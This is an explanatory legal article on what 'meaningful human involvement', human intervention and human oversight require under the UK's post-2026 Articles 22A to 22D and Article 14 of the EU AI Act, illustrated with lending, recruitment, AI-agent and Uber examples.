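# Meaningful human intervention in automated decisions: what UK GDPR Article 22 and Article 14 of the EU AI Act require

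## The two rules and when each applies

In everyday use, meaningful human intervention means a check by a person that can change what an automated system decides or recommends about someone. Two laws in Europe rely on such checks. The UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) covers organisations that take decisions about people by automated means, whatever the technology. The European Union (EU) AI Act covers AI systems and requires that people be able to supervise those it classes as high-risk. The UK rewrote its rule in February 2026, and the EU has postponed its rule until December 2027 at the earliest.

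Suppose someone applies online for a loan. The lender's software calculates a score from her income and payment history, the score falls below a cut-off, and the software refuses her a minute later. A person could be involved at several points. A loan officer could read the application before the refusal goes out and make the decision, using the score as one piece of evidence. Someone at the lender could review the case after she complains. Or a member of staff could monitor the scoring system across thousands of applications, notice that it has begun to reject nearly everyone who recently moved house, and switch it off.

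In the UK GDPR, the loan officer's part in the decision is "meaningful human involvement" and a second look at the decision is "human intervention". "Human oversight" is the AI Act's term for watching the system. The terms are easy to mix up, but a lender can provide one of these checks without providing the others.

### From Article 22 to Articles 22A to 22D

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the UK rule to France's data protection law of 6 January 1978, which limited how far a court could base an assessment of someone's behaviour on automated processing. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive widened this into a general right not to be subject to automated individual decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) kept that right in Article 22, which expressly mentions profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.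 The GDPR applied from 25 May 2018 in every EU member state, then including the UK, which kept the text as domestic law when it left.

Article 22 covered a decision if software alone made it and it had a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Cancelling a contract and refusing a social benefit both have legal effects. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but recital 71, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, gives the "automatic refusal of an online credit application" as an example. The loan refusal is therefore one of the clearest cases.

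For such decisions, Article 22 worked as a prohibition with exceptions. The lender could leave the refusal to software only if this was necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the applicant, if legislation authorised it, or if she had explicitly consented. Where the lender relied on contract or consent, she could at least obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the outcome. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU data protection authorities at the time, treated the article in its 2017 guidelines as a ban that applies from the start. The word "right" in Article 22 could suggest instead that it binds the lender only once somebody invokes it, but the Working Party rejected that reading.

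On 5 February 2026, section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's Article 22 with four new articles. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes the result as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A lender, for example, no longer has to fit its software into one of the old exceptions. It needs a lawful ground for using the applicant's data, as it would for any other use, and must provide her with safeguards. The one ground it cannot use for solely automated decisions is "recognised legitimate interests", which the same Act created for purposes such as preventing crime and responding to emergencies.

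Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", and significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The article contains no further test, so the detail is left to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, which opened a consultation on its draft guidance on 31 March 2026.

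The safeguards are in Article 22C. The controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, here the lender) must:

- give the person information about the decision
- let her make representations about it
- let her obtain human intervention
- let her contest it.

Most of the safeguards on this list were already in the old Article 22. The duty to inform is a new safeguard, although the GDPR already had separate transparency duties. The safeguards now apply to every significant decision made by software alone, whereas the old Article 22 set minimum safeguards only for decisions based on contract or consent.

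Under Article 22D, ministers can change some of this by regulation, with the approval of both Houses of Parliament. They can add safeguards and declare whether there is meaningful human involvement in a given kind of case, which is the question the other articles depend on.

If the applicant's lender had always relied on the contract exception, she has lost little and gained a clearer entitlement to information. But the lender no longer has to show that an exception applies before using software to refuse applicants. The new rule mostly protects her after she learns of the decision and objects, so people who do not object get much less protection.

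The change also alters what a lender gains by involving a person. Before February 2026, real human involvement took the decision outside the prohibition. Now the lender may automate decisions based on ordinary data anyway, and real human involvement takes them outside Article 22C instead. If a loan officer really made the decision to refuse an application, the applicant has no right under that article to have it reviewed. A lender that wants to avoid handling reviews therefore still has a reason to have an employee simply click "confirm", so the word "meaningful" matters as much as it did before.

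### The stricter rule for special category data

Article 22B keeps the prohibition for special category data, the information that data protection law treats as most sensitive, such as health, ethnicity, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Software alone may not make a significant decision based even partly on such data unless one of two conditions holds. The first is that the decision is based entirely on personal data whose use the person has explicitly agreed to. The second is that the decision is either necessary for a contract with the person or required or authorised by law, and that there is also a substantial public interest of the kind described in Article 9(2)(g) of the UK GDPR.

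Because of the word "partly", Article 22B applies to a lender whose model uses just one item of health data alongside two hundred ordinary ones. The lender will seldom be able to rely on the contract condition, because an ordinary commercial loan does not obviously serve a substantial public interest. In practice, it has to obtain explicit consent, remove the health data, or have a person take the decision.

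Erskine-Fox notes that the new provisions apply only from 5 February 2026, so a refusal on 4 February still falls under the old Article 22. Police forces work under parallel provisions in the Data Protection Act 2018, which include an exemption from some of the safeguards.

### The AI Act and human oversight

The AI Act's requirements depend on the system's level of risk, whereas the UK GDPR's rule depends on the kind of decision being made. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sets out four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. The EU bans practices at the unacceptable level, and high risk is the next level down. An AI system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, or because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device or a machine. The Commission's examples include CV-sorting software, exam scoring and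 credit scoring that denies someone a loan, so software like the lender's can fall under both laws.

The EU AI Act places duties on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and on the deployer, which uses it. A firm that sells scoring software is a provider, a bank that uses the software is a deployer, and a bank that builds and uses its own is both. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, which includes being able to override its output and stop it. The deployer must assign competent people to oversee it.

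This duty does not depend on who takes the final decision. If a loan officer weighs the score and decides for herself, the UK's Articles 22B and 22C do not cover the refusal, but a credit-scoring system in the EU remains high-risk and Article 14 still applies to it. The AI Act applies only to AI, however, so a scorecard of fixed rules that a credit analyst wrote by hand could refuse thousands of people and raise questions under data protection law alone. Article 14 also gives an applicant no right to ask the bank for human oversight of her file, whereas a UK applicant can ask for human intervention.

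### When the high-risk rules start

As of December 2026, the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and these rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and a year later for AI in regulated products. The EU postponed both dates through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The vote in June 2026 was 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The regulation is dated 8 July and, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, took effect on 27 July.

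The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, credit scoring among them, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The implementation timeline from the Parliament's research service, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, has the same two dates. (It puts the adoption of the amendment on 29 May 2026, which cannot be right, since the Parliament's own final vote came in June.)

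The legislators' main reason, given in the regulation's second recital, was that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. The standards matter because a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the Act. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. A provider designing for Article 14 today therefore has no harmonised standard on human oversight to work from.

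Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU has only given itself more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Whether or not the demands are excessive, she has a point about the extra time. The extension for Annex III is sixteen months (she counts seventeen), and it helps providers only if the missing standards are ready well before it ends.

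According to Modulos, a vendor of AI governance software, high-risk systems on the market before the new dates are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly, although those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private bank that buys a scoring system in 2026 and leaves its design alone could therefore keep using it after December 2027 without any Article 14 duty. The size of this gap depends on how often lenders rebuild their models and whether regulators treat routine retraining as a significant design change.

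### The EU's own Article 22

The UK's reform did not change the EU GDPR, which keeps Article 22 in its 2018 form. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the article broadly in the SCHUFA case of December 2023, which concerned a German credit bureau. It held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as Rijo explains. Article 22's ban can then apply to both the bureau that computes the score and the bank that refuses the loan.

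In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting the article as a list of conditions under which software may decide alone. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that this could make automation the default in employment and credit. The Council of the EU's compromise text of 21 May 2026, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), worded the article as a right again, but would let a lender rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that final talks must wait for the Parliament's position, due in February 2027.

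### A UK firm that sells into the EU

A UK firm can come under the EU AI Act without having an office in the EU. Suppose a software company in Leeds sells a credit-scoring model to a bank in Madrid. As Cooley points out, the Act applies to anyone who places AI on the EU market, wherever they are based, so the Leeds company is a provider. From 2 December 2027, it must build in the means of oversight that Article 14 requires. The Madrid bank is the deployer, and it is also responsible for its loan decisions under Article 22 of the EU GDPR.

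The EU GDPR covers firms outside the EU that offer services to people inside it, so a Leeds lender that offers loans online to people in Ireland needs one of the old exceptions before its software may refuse an Irish applicant. It also owes the applicant the safeguards of Article 22C, because the UK GDPR applies to a UK business wherever its customers live. If it scores Irish applicants with AI, it will also be a deployer under the AI Act, which covers firms abroad whose systems produce output for use in the EU. Because the UK's rule is more permissive, a lender that wants one process for both markets has to build it to the EU standard. If it lends only in the UK, the relevant rules are Articles 22A to 22D.

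The table sets out the three human roles under the UK GDPR and the AI Act.

| Role | Who must act | When | For which decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human involvement (UK GDPR, Article 22A) | A person who takes part in the decision for the controller | Before the decision takes effect | Significant decisions. Compulsory only where Article 22B or another rule bars software from deciding alone; elsewhere, a controller that does without it owes the Article 22C safeguards |
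| Human intervention (UK GDPR, Article 22C) | The controller, through a person who reviews the case | After the decision, when the individual asks | Significant decisions that software took alone |
| Human oversight (AI Act, Article 14) | The provider, which builds in the means, and the deployer, which assigns the people | While the system is in use, once the high-risk rules apply | Any output of a high-risk AI system, whether or not a person takes the final decision |

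## Deciding whether a person really took the decision

To find out whether Articles 22B and 22C cover its refusals, a lender has to answer three questions: what the decision was, whether it was significant, and whether a person was meaningfully involved in taking it. The ICO sets out the same questions in its draft guidance of 31 March 2026, and warns in the chapter on automated decision-making (ADM), *What is ADM?* (2026), that they should be considered together. An organisation that misidentifies the decision will probably also look for human involvement at the wrong stage of the process.

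In recruitment, software can easily take decisions that no person reviews. For example, a retailer's software scores job applications and rejects most of them overnight, and a manager then interviews the best five and hires one. The manager clearly decided who got the job, but for an applicant whom the software rejected, the decision that matters is the rejection, and nobody looked at it. The ICO has found that many employers who automate recruitment are probably taking solely automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

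### Finding the decision and judging its effect

The UK GDPR does not define "decision". The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) defines it broadly as "a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis", which may influence what happens next or engage someone's rights. It excludes cases where software merely applies a rule that a human has already set. For example, when a shop chooses which payment cards to accept, the shop has made the decision and its till only applies it. A lettings platform's software does make a decision if it assesses someone's letting history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour and then blocks the lease, because the outcome depends on an evaluation of the person.

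The distinction is less clear than these two examples suggest. A lender's hand-written scorecard is also a set of rules that people fixed in advance, but it evaluates an applicant's income and history, as the lettings platform does. The ICO also lists working out someone's tax bill among decisions with a legal effect, although much of that work is applying fixed rules. A controller's argument that "the software only applies our policy" fails on the ICO's reading if the software evaluates anything about the person.

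Significance is usually easier to judge. Refusing a visa or issuing a fine has a legal effect. A "similarly significant" effect is an equivalent impact on someone's circumstances, behaviour, opportunities or choices. Freezing a bank account after a fraud alert can have such an effect, but a film recommendation rarely will. Significance also depends on the person's situation. An extra £20 a month for car insurance is a nuisance to one driver but may stop another from getting to work. The ICO advises controllers to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can confidently tell such people apart. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that some of the new examples, such as dynamic pricing, could bring more kinds of business within the rules.

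### What the statute requires of the human

The words "in the taking of the decision" in Article 22A(1)(a) exclude someone who only monitors the scoring system or answers complaints about it.

The same section of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* also rewrote the rule for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An override button that nobody ever presses would arguably provide that opportunity. For lenders, employers and most public bodies, Parliament used the more demanding phrase "meaningful human involvement", which is a good reason to think an unused button is not enough for them.

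Article 22A(2) requires consideration of how far a decision rests on profiling, but it does not limit how much profiling a decision may involve, and profiling does not rule out meaningful human involvement. The ICO explains that the requirement exists because profiling is often so complex that a reviewer cannot fully explain or challenge the result.

In one of the ICO's examples, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late several times, and the HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. The manager can compare each late arrival with the rota and ask the employee what happened. If the system had instead produced a "reliability score" of 31 out of 100 from hundreds of patterns in the employee's behaviour, she would have nothing comparable to check. She would need to know much more about the system,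 and have other evidence about the employee, before her approval could count as a real decision.

### The five criteria

The ICO's draft lists five non-exhaustive criteria for the person involved. The reviewer should apply them each time she makes a decision about someone. The loan officer from the previous section can pass or fail each one.

The officer has to review the application while she can still affect the outcome. Her review is in time if the software queues each application with a recommendation and the applicant hears nothing until she has dealt with it. If the software emails the refusal immediately and she reads the file that afternoon, software alone has already taken the decision, even if she is thorough and reverses a third of the refusals.

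The reviewer must also be able to influence the outcome, which depends partly on the options the software gives her. A loan officer has that ability if she can enter "approve" when the system recommends refusal, and the loan then goes through. If her only options are "confirm" and "run again", she can't influence the outcome, because the software will give the same data the same score.

The ICO lists discretion and authority to alter the decision separately from the ability to influence it. It does not explain the difference, but presumably the software may let a reviewer make a change that the employer forbids. For example, a loan officer who may approve any loan up to £10,000 on her own judgement has authority. A colleague uses the same software, but his manager has told him never to approve an application that scores below 500, so he has no authority over those applications, whatever his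 job title.

The reviewer should be "suitably trained and qualified to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations, and risks". A trained officer might know that the model treats a short credit history as a risk, so it marks down people who have recently moved to the UK. She can look for other evidence that they pay their bills. An officer who has worked in lending for twenty years but knows only that a red flag means "refuse" does not meet this criterion. Slaughter and May think this guidance puts more emphasis on the reviewer's capacity than the earlier guidance did.

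Finally, the officer should take into account the data and factors behind the decision. Suppose the file includes a letter in which the applicant's bank admits that it caused two missed payments. An officer who reads the letter and considers how it affects the score passes this test, even if she then refuses the loan for another reason, but an officer who sees only a name and a score does not.

The criteria concern what the officer looked at and what power she had to change the outcome. She can meet them and still agree with the software. If the score is right, a careful officer will usually reach the same answer, so agreement in a single case is no evidence that she did nothing.

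### Why spot checks, design work and data entry do not count

A lender might have an officer examine every twentieth refusal before it goes out. This is a sensible way to find faults in the scoring system, and the refusals she examines may well have meaningful human involvement, but the other nineteen in every twenty have none. The ICO rejects ad hoc spot checks because Article 22A applies to each decision about each person.

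The ICO says that designing or building a system is not meaningful involvement, because designers influence results without deciding individual cases. An analyst who raises the cut-off score from 500 to 520 may change the outcome for thousands of applicants, but she does so months before any of them applies, knows nothing about them, and cannot alter a specific refusal.

A lending decision is still solely automated if the only person involved is a clerk who types figures from the applicant's payslips into the system. She handles the individual case before the decision is made, and a typing error could change the result, but she doesn't judge whether to lend. The software decides that after she presses "submit".

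### What to write down

The ICO says that organisations should keep a record of how the human was involved, without prescribing its contents. An entry such as "approved by J. Smith, 14:02" shows that somebody clicked. To show that the officer met the five criteria, a lender would sensibly record:

- what the software recommended, and when the officer saw it
- which documents and data she opened
- what she decided and her main reason, including when she agreed with the software
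- when the decision went to the applicant
- what training and authority she had at the time.

The reason is the item most likely to be missing, because writing one takes time, and it is also the hardest to supply later. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture he gave as a Supreme Court justice, Lord Sales (2025) explained that courts resist new reasons that a public body gives after being challenged, particularly if no record from the time supports them. He thought the same concern should apply to automated decisions. A private lender faces a similar practical problem if the ICO asks about a refusal from eight months ago and the officer cannot remember it.

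### A manager with ten hours

Many organisations could predict by arithmetic that their human check will fail. Suppose the retailer receives 1,000 applications, and reading one fairly takes six minutes. Reading them all would take 100 hours. The hiring manager has ten hours, so she can read 100 applications, and the software's score decides the other 900.

The 900 rejections are solely automated decisions, and they are probably significant because they concern a job. The retailer can accurately call the process human-led only for the other 100 applications, which a manager read carefully before choosing whom to hire. It makes no difference whether those 100 had the highest scores or were a random sample.

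If she instead opened all 1,000 files in her ten hours, she would have 36 seconds for each. The ICO sets no minimum time, and 36 seconds may be enough to see that an applicant for a driving job has no licence, but it is too short to read a CV, consider how the software scored it and decide whether the score is fair. Time pressure also gives people a reason to go along with the software. Researchers have tested this tendency, known as automation bias, in experiments.

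The retailer has a few legitimate options. It can find the other 90 hours by giving nine more managers ten hours each. It can reduce the number of applications that need a full reading, for example by closing the advertisement earlier. Or it can accept that software decides 900 cases and give those applicants the Article 22C safeguards. If the score draws on health data, those 900 rejections must also meet one of the conditions in Article 22B.

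### Several automated stages before anyone looks

The retailer's process has one automated step followed by one human step, but real systems often have more. A loan application may pass through a fraud filter, an affordability model, a credit score and a pricing model before an officer opens the file. In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) described five complications that such chains raise under the EU's Article 22. Article 22A raises the same problems, because it too refers to "the decision" as though there were only one.

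A generally adequate human check can still miss a whole group of people. If the fraud filter removes 50 of the lender's applicants before the officer sees the queue, those 50 get no human involvement, even if she considers the rest carefully.

Another question is which step counts as the decision. The officer refuses the loan, but perhaps because a credit bureau's score was low. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the decision would be the score, but UK courts may consider that judgment without having to follow it. It is also unclear whose experience determines whether a decision is significant. An extra identity check may delay most applicants by a minute but cause a few to lose a house purchase. Binns and Veale ask whether the check is significant for everyone because of what it could do, or only for the people it actually harms. The ICO advises protecting everyone when the groups are hard to separate,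 which is close to the first answer.

Their fourth complication is harder to fix. Automation early in the process can rule out results before a person is involved. For example, the pricing model might send the officer two options, a refusal or a loan at 29% interest, when a differently built model would also have offered 12%. She has full authority and good training, and she chooses freely between the two, but the most important choice, whether to offer 12%, is no longer open to her. One could argue that she lacks the "ability to influence the outcome" in the ICO's sense, although a lender would reply that she plainly influenced it by choosing the loan.

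The fifth is that looking only at the last step distracts from all of this. Reviewing the article for Jotwell, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt called this point perhaps the most significant of the five, because earlier automated decisions shape the choices open to the person who makes the final one. Automated sorting can also affect how much attention a case receives. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* describes triage systems that determine the type or quality of human judgement a case requires. The Home Office has used a tool of this general kind to grade visa applications by risk, and Sales says the tool's ratings significantly affected the outcomes.

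The ICO's draft partly deals with long chains by allowing an early step to count as a separate decision. In one example, hospital software sorts incoming patients by urgency. The ICO treats the sorting as automated decision-making if no human is meaningfully involved, even though in most hospitals a clinician will eventually see the patient. On this approach, the lender should check whether each step in its chain can significantly affect anyone. The fraud filter would count as a separate decision for the 50 people it removes. The missing 12% loan is harder, because nobody received a notice that the model had withheld it.

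Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could produce "clear, fair and consistent interpretations" for many realistic cases. The ICO's examples are a reasonable start on the simpler chains, but they don't resolve the pricing problem.

### AI agents

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps, often using other programs and data sources. A lender can map the stages of an ordinary scoring system in advance, but an agent may go through different stages for each applicant.

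The ICO's call for evidence on AI agents ran from 8 October to 20 November 2026. Automated decision-making was one of its six themes (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). Five of the ICO's 30 specific requests for evidence concerned automated decisions, including one about how logging can support lawful decisions that pass through several stages (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*). The regulator does not expect agents to get special treatment. The ICO's Richard Nevinson said, "Autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

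Earlier in the year, the ICO had been more tentative about what humans could do. In the *Data protection and privacy risks* chapter of its January report on agents, it said that agents take many actions and decisions to reach a goal, which could leave less opportunity for meaningful human intervention. It was also unsure whether organisations could effectively monitor a growing number of agents, and thought they might need "supervisor agents" to help. In the *Next steps* chapter, the ICO described the report as early thinking and asked readers not to treat it as guidance.

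Article 22A can still give fairly clear answers. Suppose the retailer tells an agent to find five good candidates from 200 applications and invite them to interview. The manager who writes the instruction and sets the agent's limits is in the same position as the analyst who set the cut-off score, because both acted before anyone's case came up. If she approves the five names before the invitations go out, she may be meaningfully involved in inviting those five. She has had no part in rejecting the other 195 unless she looked at them too. Those rejections remain solely automated even if a supervisor agent checks every one and catches many mistakes, because the supervisor agent is not a human.

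Many agents let their users require permission for certain actions. The ICO gives the example of an agent that may buy things up to a set price and must ask before spending more. The retailer could likewise make its agent stop before each rejection and show the manager the application and the agent's reasons for rejecting it. This could satisfy the test, but the agent would then save her only the work of sorting the applications. She would still need about 20 hours to consider all 200 at six minutes each.

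### How settled the test is

The five criteria come from draft guidance. The ICO's consultation on it ended on 29 May 2026, and Slaughter and May cautioned that its positions might still change. The ICO says on its guidance page, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), that it will withdraw the previous version once it has finalised the new one. It had apparently not done so by 13 November, when its report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), listed "forthcoming AI and ADM guidance products" among its next steps. An organisation designing a review process in December 2026 should therefore treat the criteria as the best available indication of what the regulator will expect.

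In the draft, the ICO uses "must", "should" and "could" to separate legal requirements from good practice, as Rijo notes. It is firmest on timing, saying that an organisation "must" ensure the human involvement comes before it applies the decision. It says only that a reviewer "should" meet the five criteria and that the organisation "should" keep records. The guidance does not bind courts, which could interpret Article 22A differently on any of these points.

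Ministers could change the test more directly, because Article 22D(1) lets them make regulations declaring when human involvement is meaningful. They could provide that a reviewer who sees only a score is never meaningfully involved, which would bring more decisions under Article 22C, or that a quick confirmation is enough in some industry, which would remove decisions from it. Article 22D(4) prevents ministers from using their separate power over the safeguards to amend Article 22C, but they could still reduce the number of people it protects by declaring more kinds of human involvement meaningful. Parliament's approval is the main check on this. Article 22D(2) gives ministers a similar power over "similarly significant" effects, but not legal ones.

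The ICO is also preparing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making, which it will take into account when it enforces the law. Slaughter and May expected the code in 2026, but that now looks unlikely because the evidence on agents that the ICO wants to use for it was not due until 20 November. The government accepts in *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data-intensive technologies* that AI "may test how these rules are interpreted and applied in practice".

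### Whether a weak check can leave people worse off

The same software might recommend refusing two applicants. The first is refused by the software alone, so she has the rights in Article 22C. An officer reads the second applicant's file for three minutes, understands the system reasonably well, and follows the recommendation. If this review counts as meaningful involvement, the second applicant has none of these rights. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that people in this position lose the safeguards even where AI materially influenced the outcome.

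The second applicant gets three minutes of an officer's attention but loses the chance to require someone to reconsider the decision. This leaves the applicant worse off if the officer nearly always follows the score.

In law, a token check does not count as meaningful involvement, so the safeguards still apply. But this is of limited use to an applicant who does not know what the officer did. The lender classifies its own decisions, and if it wrongly believes that its officers are meaningfully involved, it will not send the information that Article 22C requires. The applicant may then never learn that she had grounds to object. She can ask for a copy of her personal data, which may include notes on her file, but she has to think of doing so.

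The general data protection principles, the transparency duties and the need for a legal basis apply whether or not a decision falls under Article 22, a point made by Binns and Veale that Hildebrandt recalls in a review for Jotwell. The same is true of the UK's replacement for Article 22. A lender must still use accurate data and treat applicants fairly, and equality law prohibits discrimination whether a person or software makes the decision. These duties protect the second applicant from some bad decisions, but they do not give her a general right to have a person reconsider a refusal that was lawful but unwise.

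Administrative law also requires public officials to exercise for themselves any discretion Parliament has given them, and to consider the individual case. Courts have found improper delegation where a minister merely acted as a "rubber stamp" for other people's advice. Sales suggests that using an automated system could be lawful where the human can show real oversight, has the authority and competence to change the decision, and has considered all the relevant data, conditions very close to the ICO's list. If a benefits officer clicks "confirm" without reading, the decision could therefore be both solely automated under Article 22A and unlawful under administrative law. Butler (2025) is less confident, and concludes in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government* that the doctrine on delegation faces serious challenges in accommodating algorithmic decisions.

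Huq relies on a different duty, the duty to inquire, which comes from the Tameside case, reported in 1977. Tameside's council had agreed to replace its grammar schools with comprehensives. After a local election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils before the school year began. The Secretary of State for Education doubted that it could do this in time, especially as teachers had threatened not to cooperate, and ordered it to carry out the original plan. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister had not done enough, because he never established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

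Huq argues that an official who relies on an AI recommendation can make the same mistake. She may know the facts of a claim but not whether the system is suitable for such claims or how often it is wrong. Where the AI materially influences her decision, he says, reasonable inquiry should cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the individual facts. How much she must inquire depends on the statute and on how heavily she relies on the system. If the second applicant were claiming a benefit instead of a loan, this duty would help her in the cases where Article 22C does not.

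But the courts have kept the duty narrow. In the 2014 Plantagenet Alliance case, about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide what to investigate. A court will step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not merely because another inquiry would have been sensible. In Balajigari (2019), the Court of Appeal said that the wider an official's discretion, the more important it is that she has the relevant information, which is somewhat more helpful to claimants.

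Paul Craig, a leading writer on administrative law, questions whether this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate. He argues that if an official relies substantially on a recommendation, information about the system's reliability may become so central that deciding without it is irrational. Courts could take this approach without a new test, but it will work best against an authority that knew almost nothing about its system. An authority that had commissioned one mediocre evaluation could probably defend itself, and Craig's closer scrutiny would give a claimant more arguments against it.

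Judicial review is also a poor substitute for asking the department to look again. The court does not normally order the authority to disclose documents or consider whether the decision was right. Sales expects challenges to automated systems to need expert evidence and inaccessible technical details, which claimants must gather within short deadlines. Few people will do this over a single benefit payment. The Tameside duty binds only public authorities, so it does not help someone refused by a private lender. The lender could still offer her the steps in Article 22C, because the UK GDPR does not stop a controller from reviewing a decision that a human took.

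## How regulators and courts have exposed token review

People who are turned down can seldom tell whether anyone really reviewed their case, so most public evidence of token review comes from regulators that asked how reviews were done and courts that asked for proof.

### Red, amber and green candidates

Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO talked to more than 30 employers about how they use software to hire people. Its report, *Recruitment rewired*, came out on 31 March 2026 with the draft guidance. The employers mostly used automated tools early in hiring, for jobs that attract many applicants and for graduate posts where applicants have little experience to compare. One company in the *Key findings* chapter receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 roles, and everyone who meets the basic requirements takes a personality assessment.

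These tools often produce a "fit" score. The recruiter weights qualities such as adaptability or resourcefulness, and the software scores each candidate's answers against them. Most employers told the ICO that the scores only supported a human decision, because a hiring manager looked at them on a dashboard and manually selected which candidates went through.

The ICO's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* includes a case study of a manager who reviews candidates' automated scores. She can see whether each candidate scored red, amber or green, and can open their answers. She was trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the green candidates, may look at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that she has rubber-stamped the red rejections, which makes them solely automated decisions.

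On paper, this manager met most of the ICO's five criteria. She had the underlying answers and the right instructions, and she could presumably have put a red candidate through. But she didn't use any of this for the people at the bottom of the list.

A red score reflects an evaluation of an applicant's resourcefulness or adaptability, which the manager cannot check without reading the answers. A glance might be enough to check plain facts, but employers often screen for those separately, with yes-or-no "kill questions" about, for example, the right to work in the UK. The ICO treats these questions as fixed rules, not as decisions.

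### Automated for some candidates and human for others

The manager does decide which green candidates to invite, because she reads their answers and weighs them against the score. Article 22A applies to each decision about each person, so one hiring process can include both human and automated decisions. Even if the manager clicks the same button for every candidate, a green candidate's invitation is a human decision, a red candidate's rejection is an automated one, and an amber candidate's result is one or the other depending on whether she opened the file.

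In the ICO's case study, the manager gave the red candidates only a glance because the software had marked them red. An employer could object that managers have always skimmed applications. But a manager who rejects a CV after five seconds still makes the decision herself, even if she makes it badly, so Articles 22B and 22C do not apply. If the manager in the case study had skimmed everyone's answers without seeing a score, she too would have made the decisions herself, and unsuccessful candidates would have had fewer rights under the UK GDPR.

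This division gives the Article 22C safeguards to the people most likely to want them, as long as the employer knows about it. Many of the employers did not think they were making automated decisions, so they had not put those safeguards in place. Their privacy notices often gave only general information about the tools or referred candidates to another company's policy. Many did have ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision, which the ICO thought were a good basis to build on.

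The ICO now expects employers either to apply the safeguards or to change their processes so that a person is meaningfully involved in each decision about each candidate. It wrote to the employers that were probably making automated decisions, giving them specific recommendations and a deadline. Sixteen have agreed to act, according to the ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), but the ICO has not said what each will change. It generally expects employers to tell candidates when decisions are automated and how the software works, explain how to challenge a decision and request a human review, and test regularly for bias.

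The study is limited as evidence because the employers took part voluntarily and the ICO did not conduct an audit or an investigation. The ICO says it "frequently saw evidence" that managers were unlikely to review low-scoring candidates, but gives no count. It also did not look at outcomes, so the number of good candidates the employers lost this way is unknown. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator may also be more careful than most, in which case practice among other employers would be worse. In a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

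### The two reviewers at Uber

Uber's human review of suspected fraud appeared more thorough than a hiring manager's glance. Four drivers went to the Dutch courts after Uber permanently deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber replied that its software only flagged possible fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that two members of Uber's risk team made the final decision, and internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's signal.

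In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted that two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account, and it considered this meaningful human intervention, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. It held that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions. It had also failed to make clear what qualifications and knowledge they had, in a passage that TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* quotes. The team worked from an office in Krakow, and nobody there had heard the drivers' side. The court had no examples or figures, WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds, of cases in which the team had spoken to a driver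 after a temporary block and then decided what to do. (WageIndicator's summary of the outcome has the court finding meaningful intervention in every case, which contradicts both its own account of the reasoning and the other reports.)

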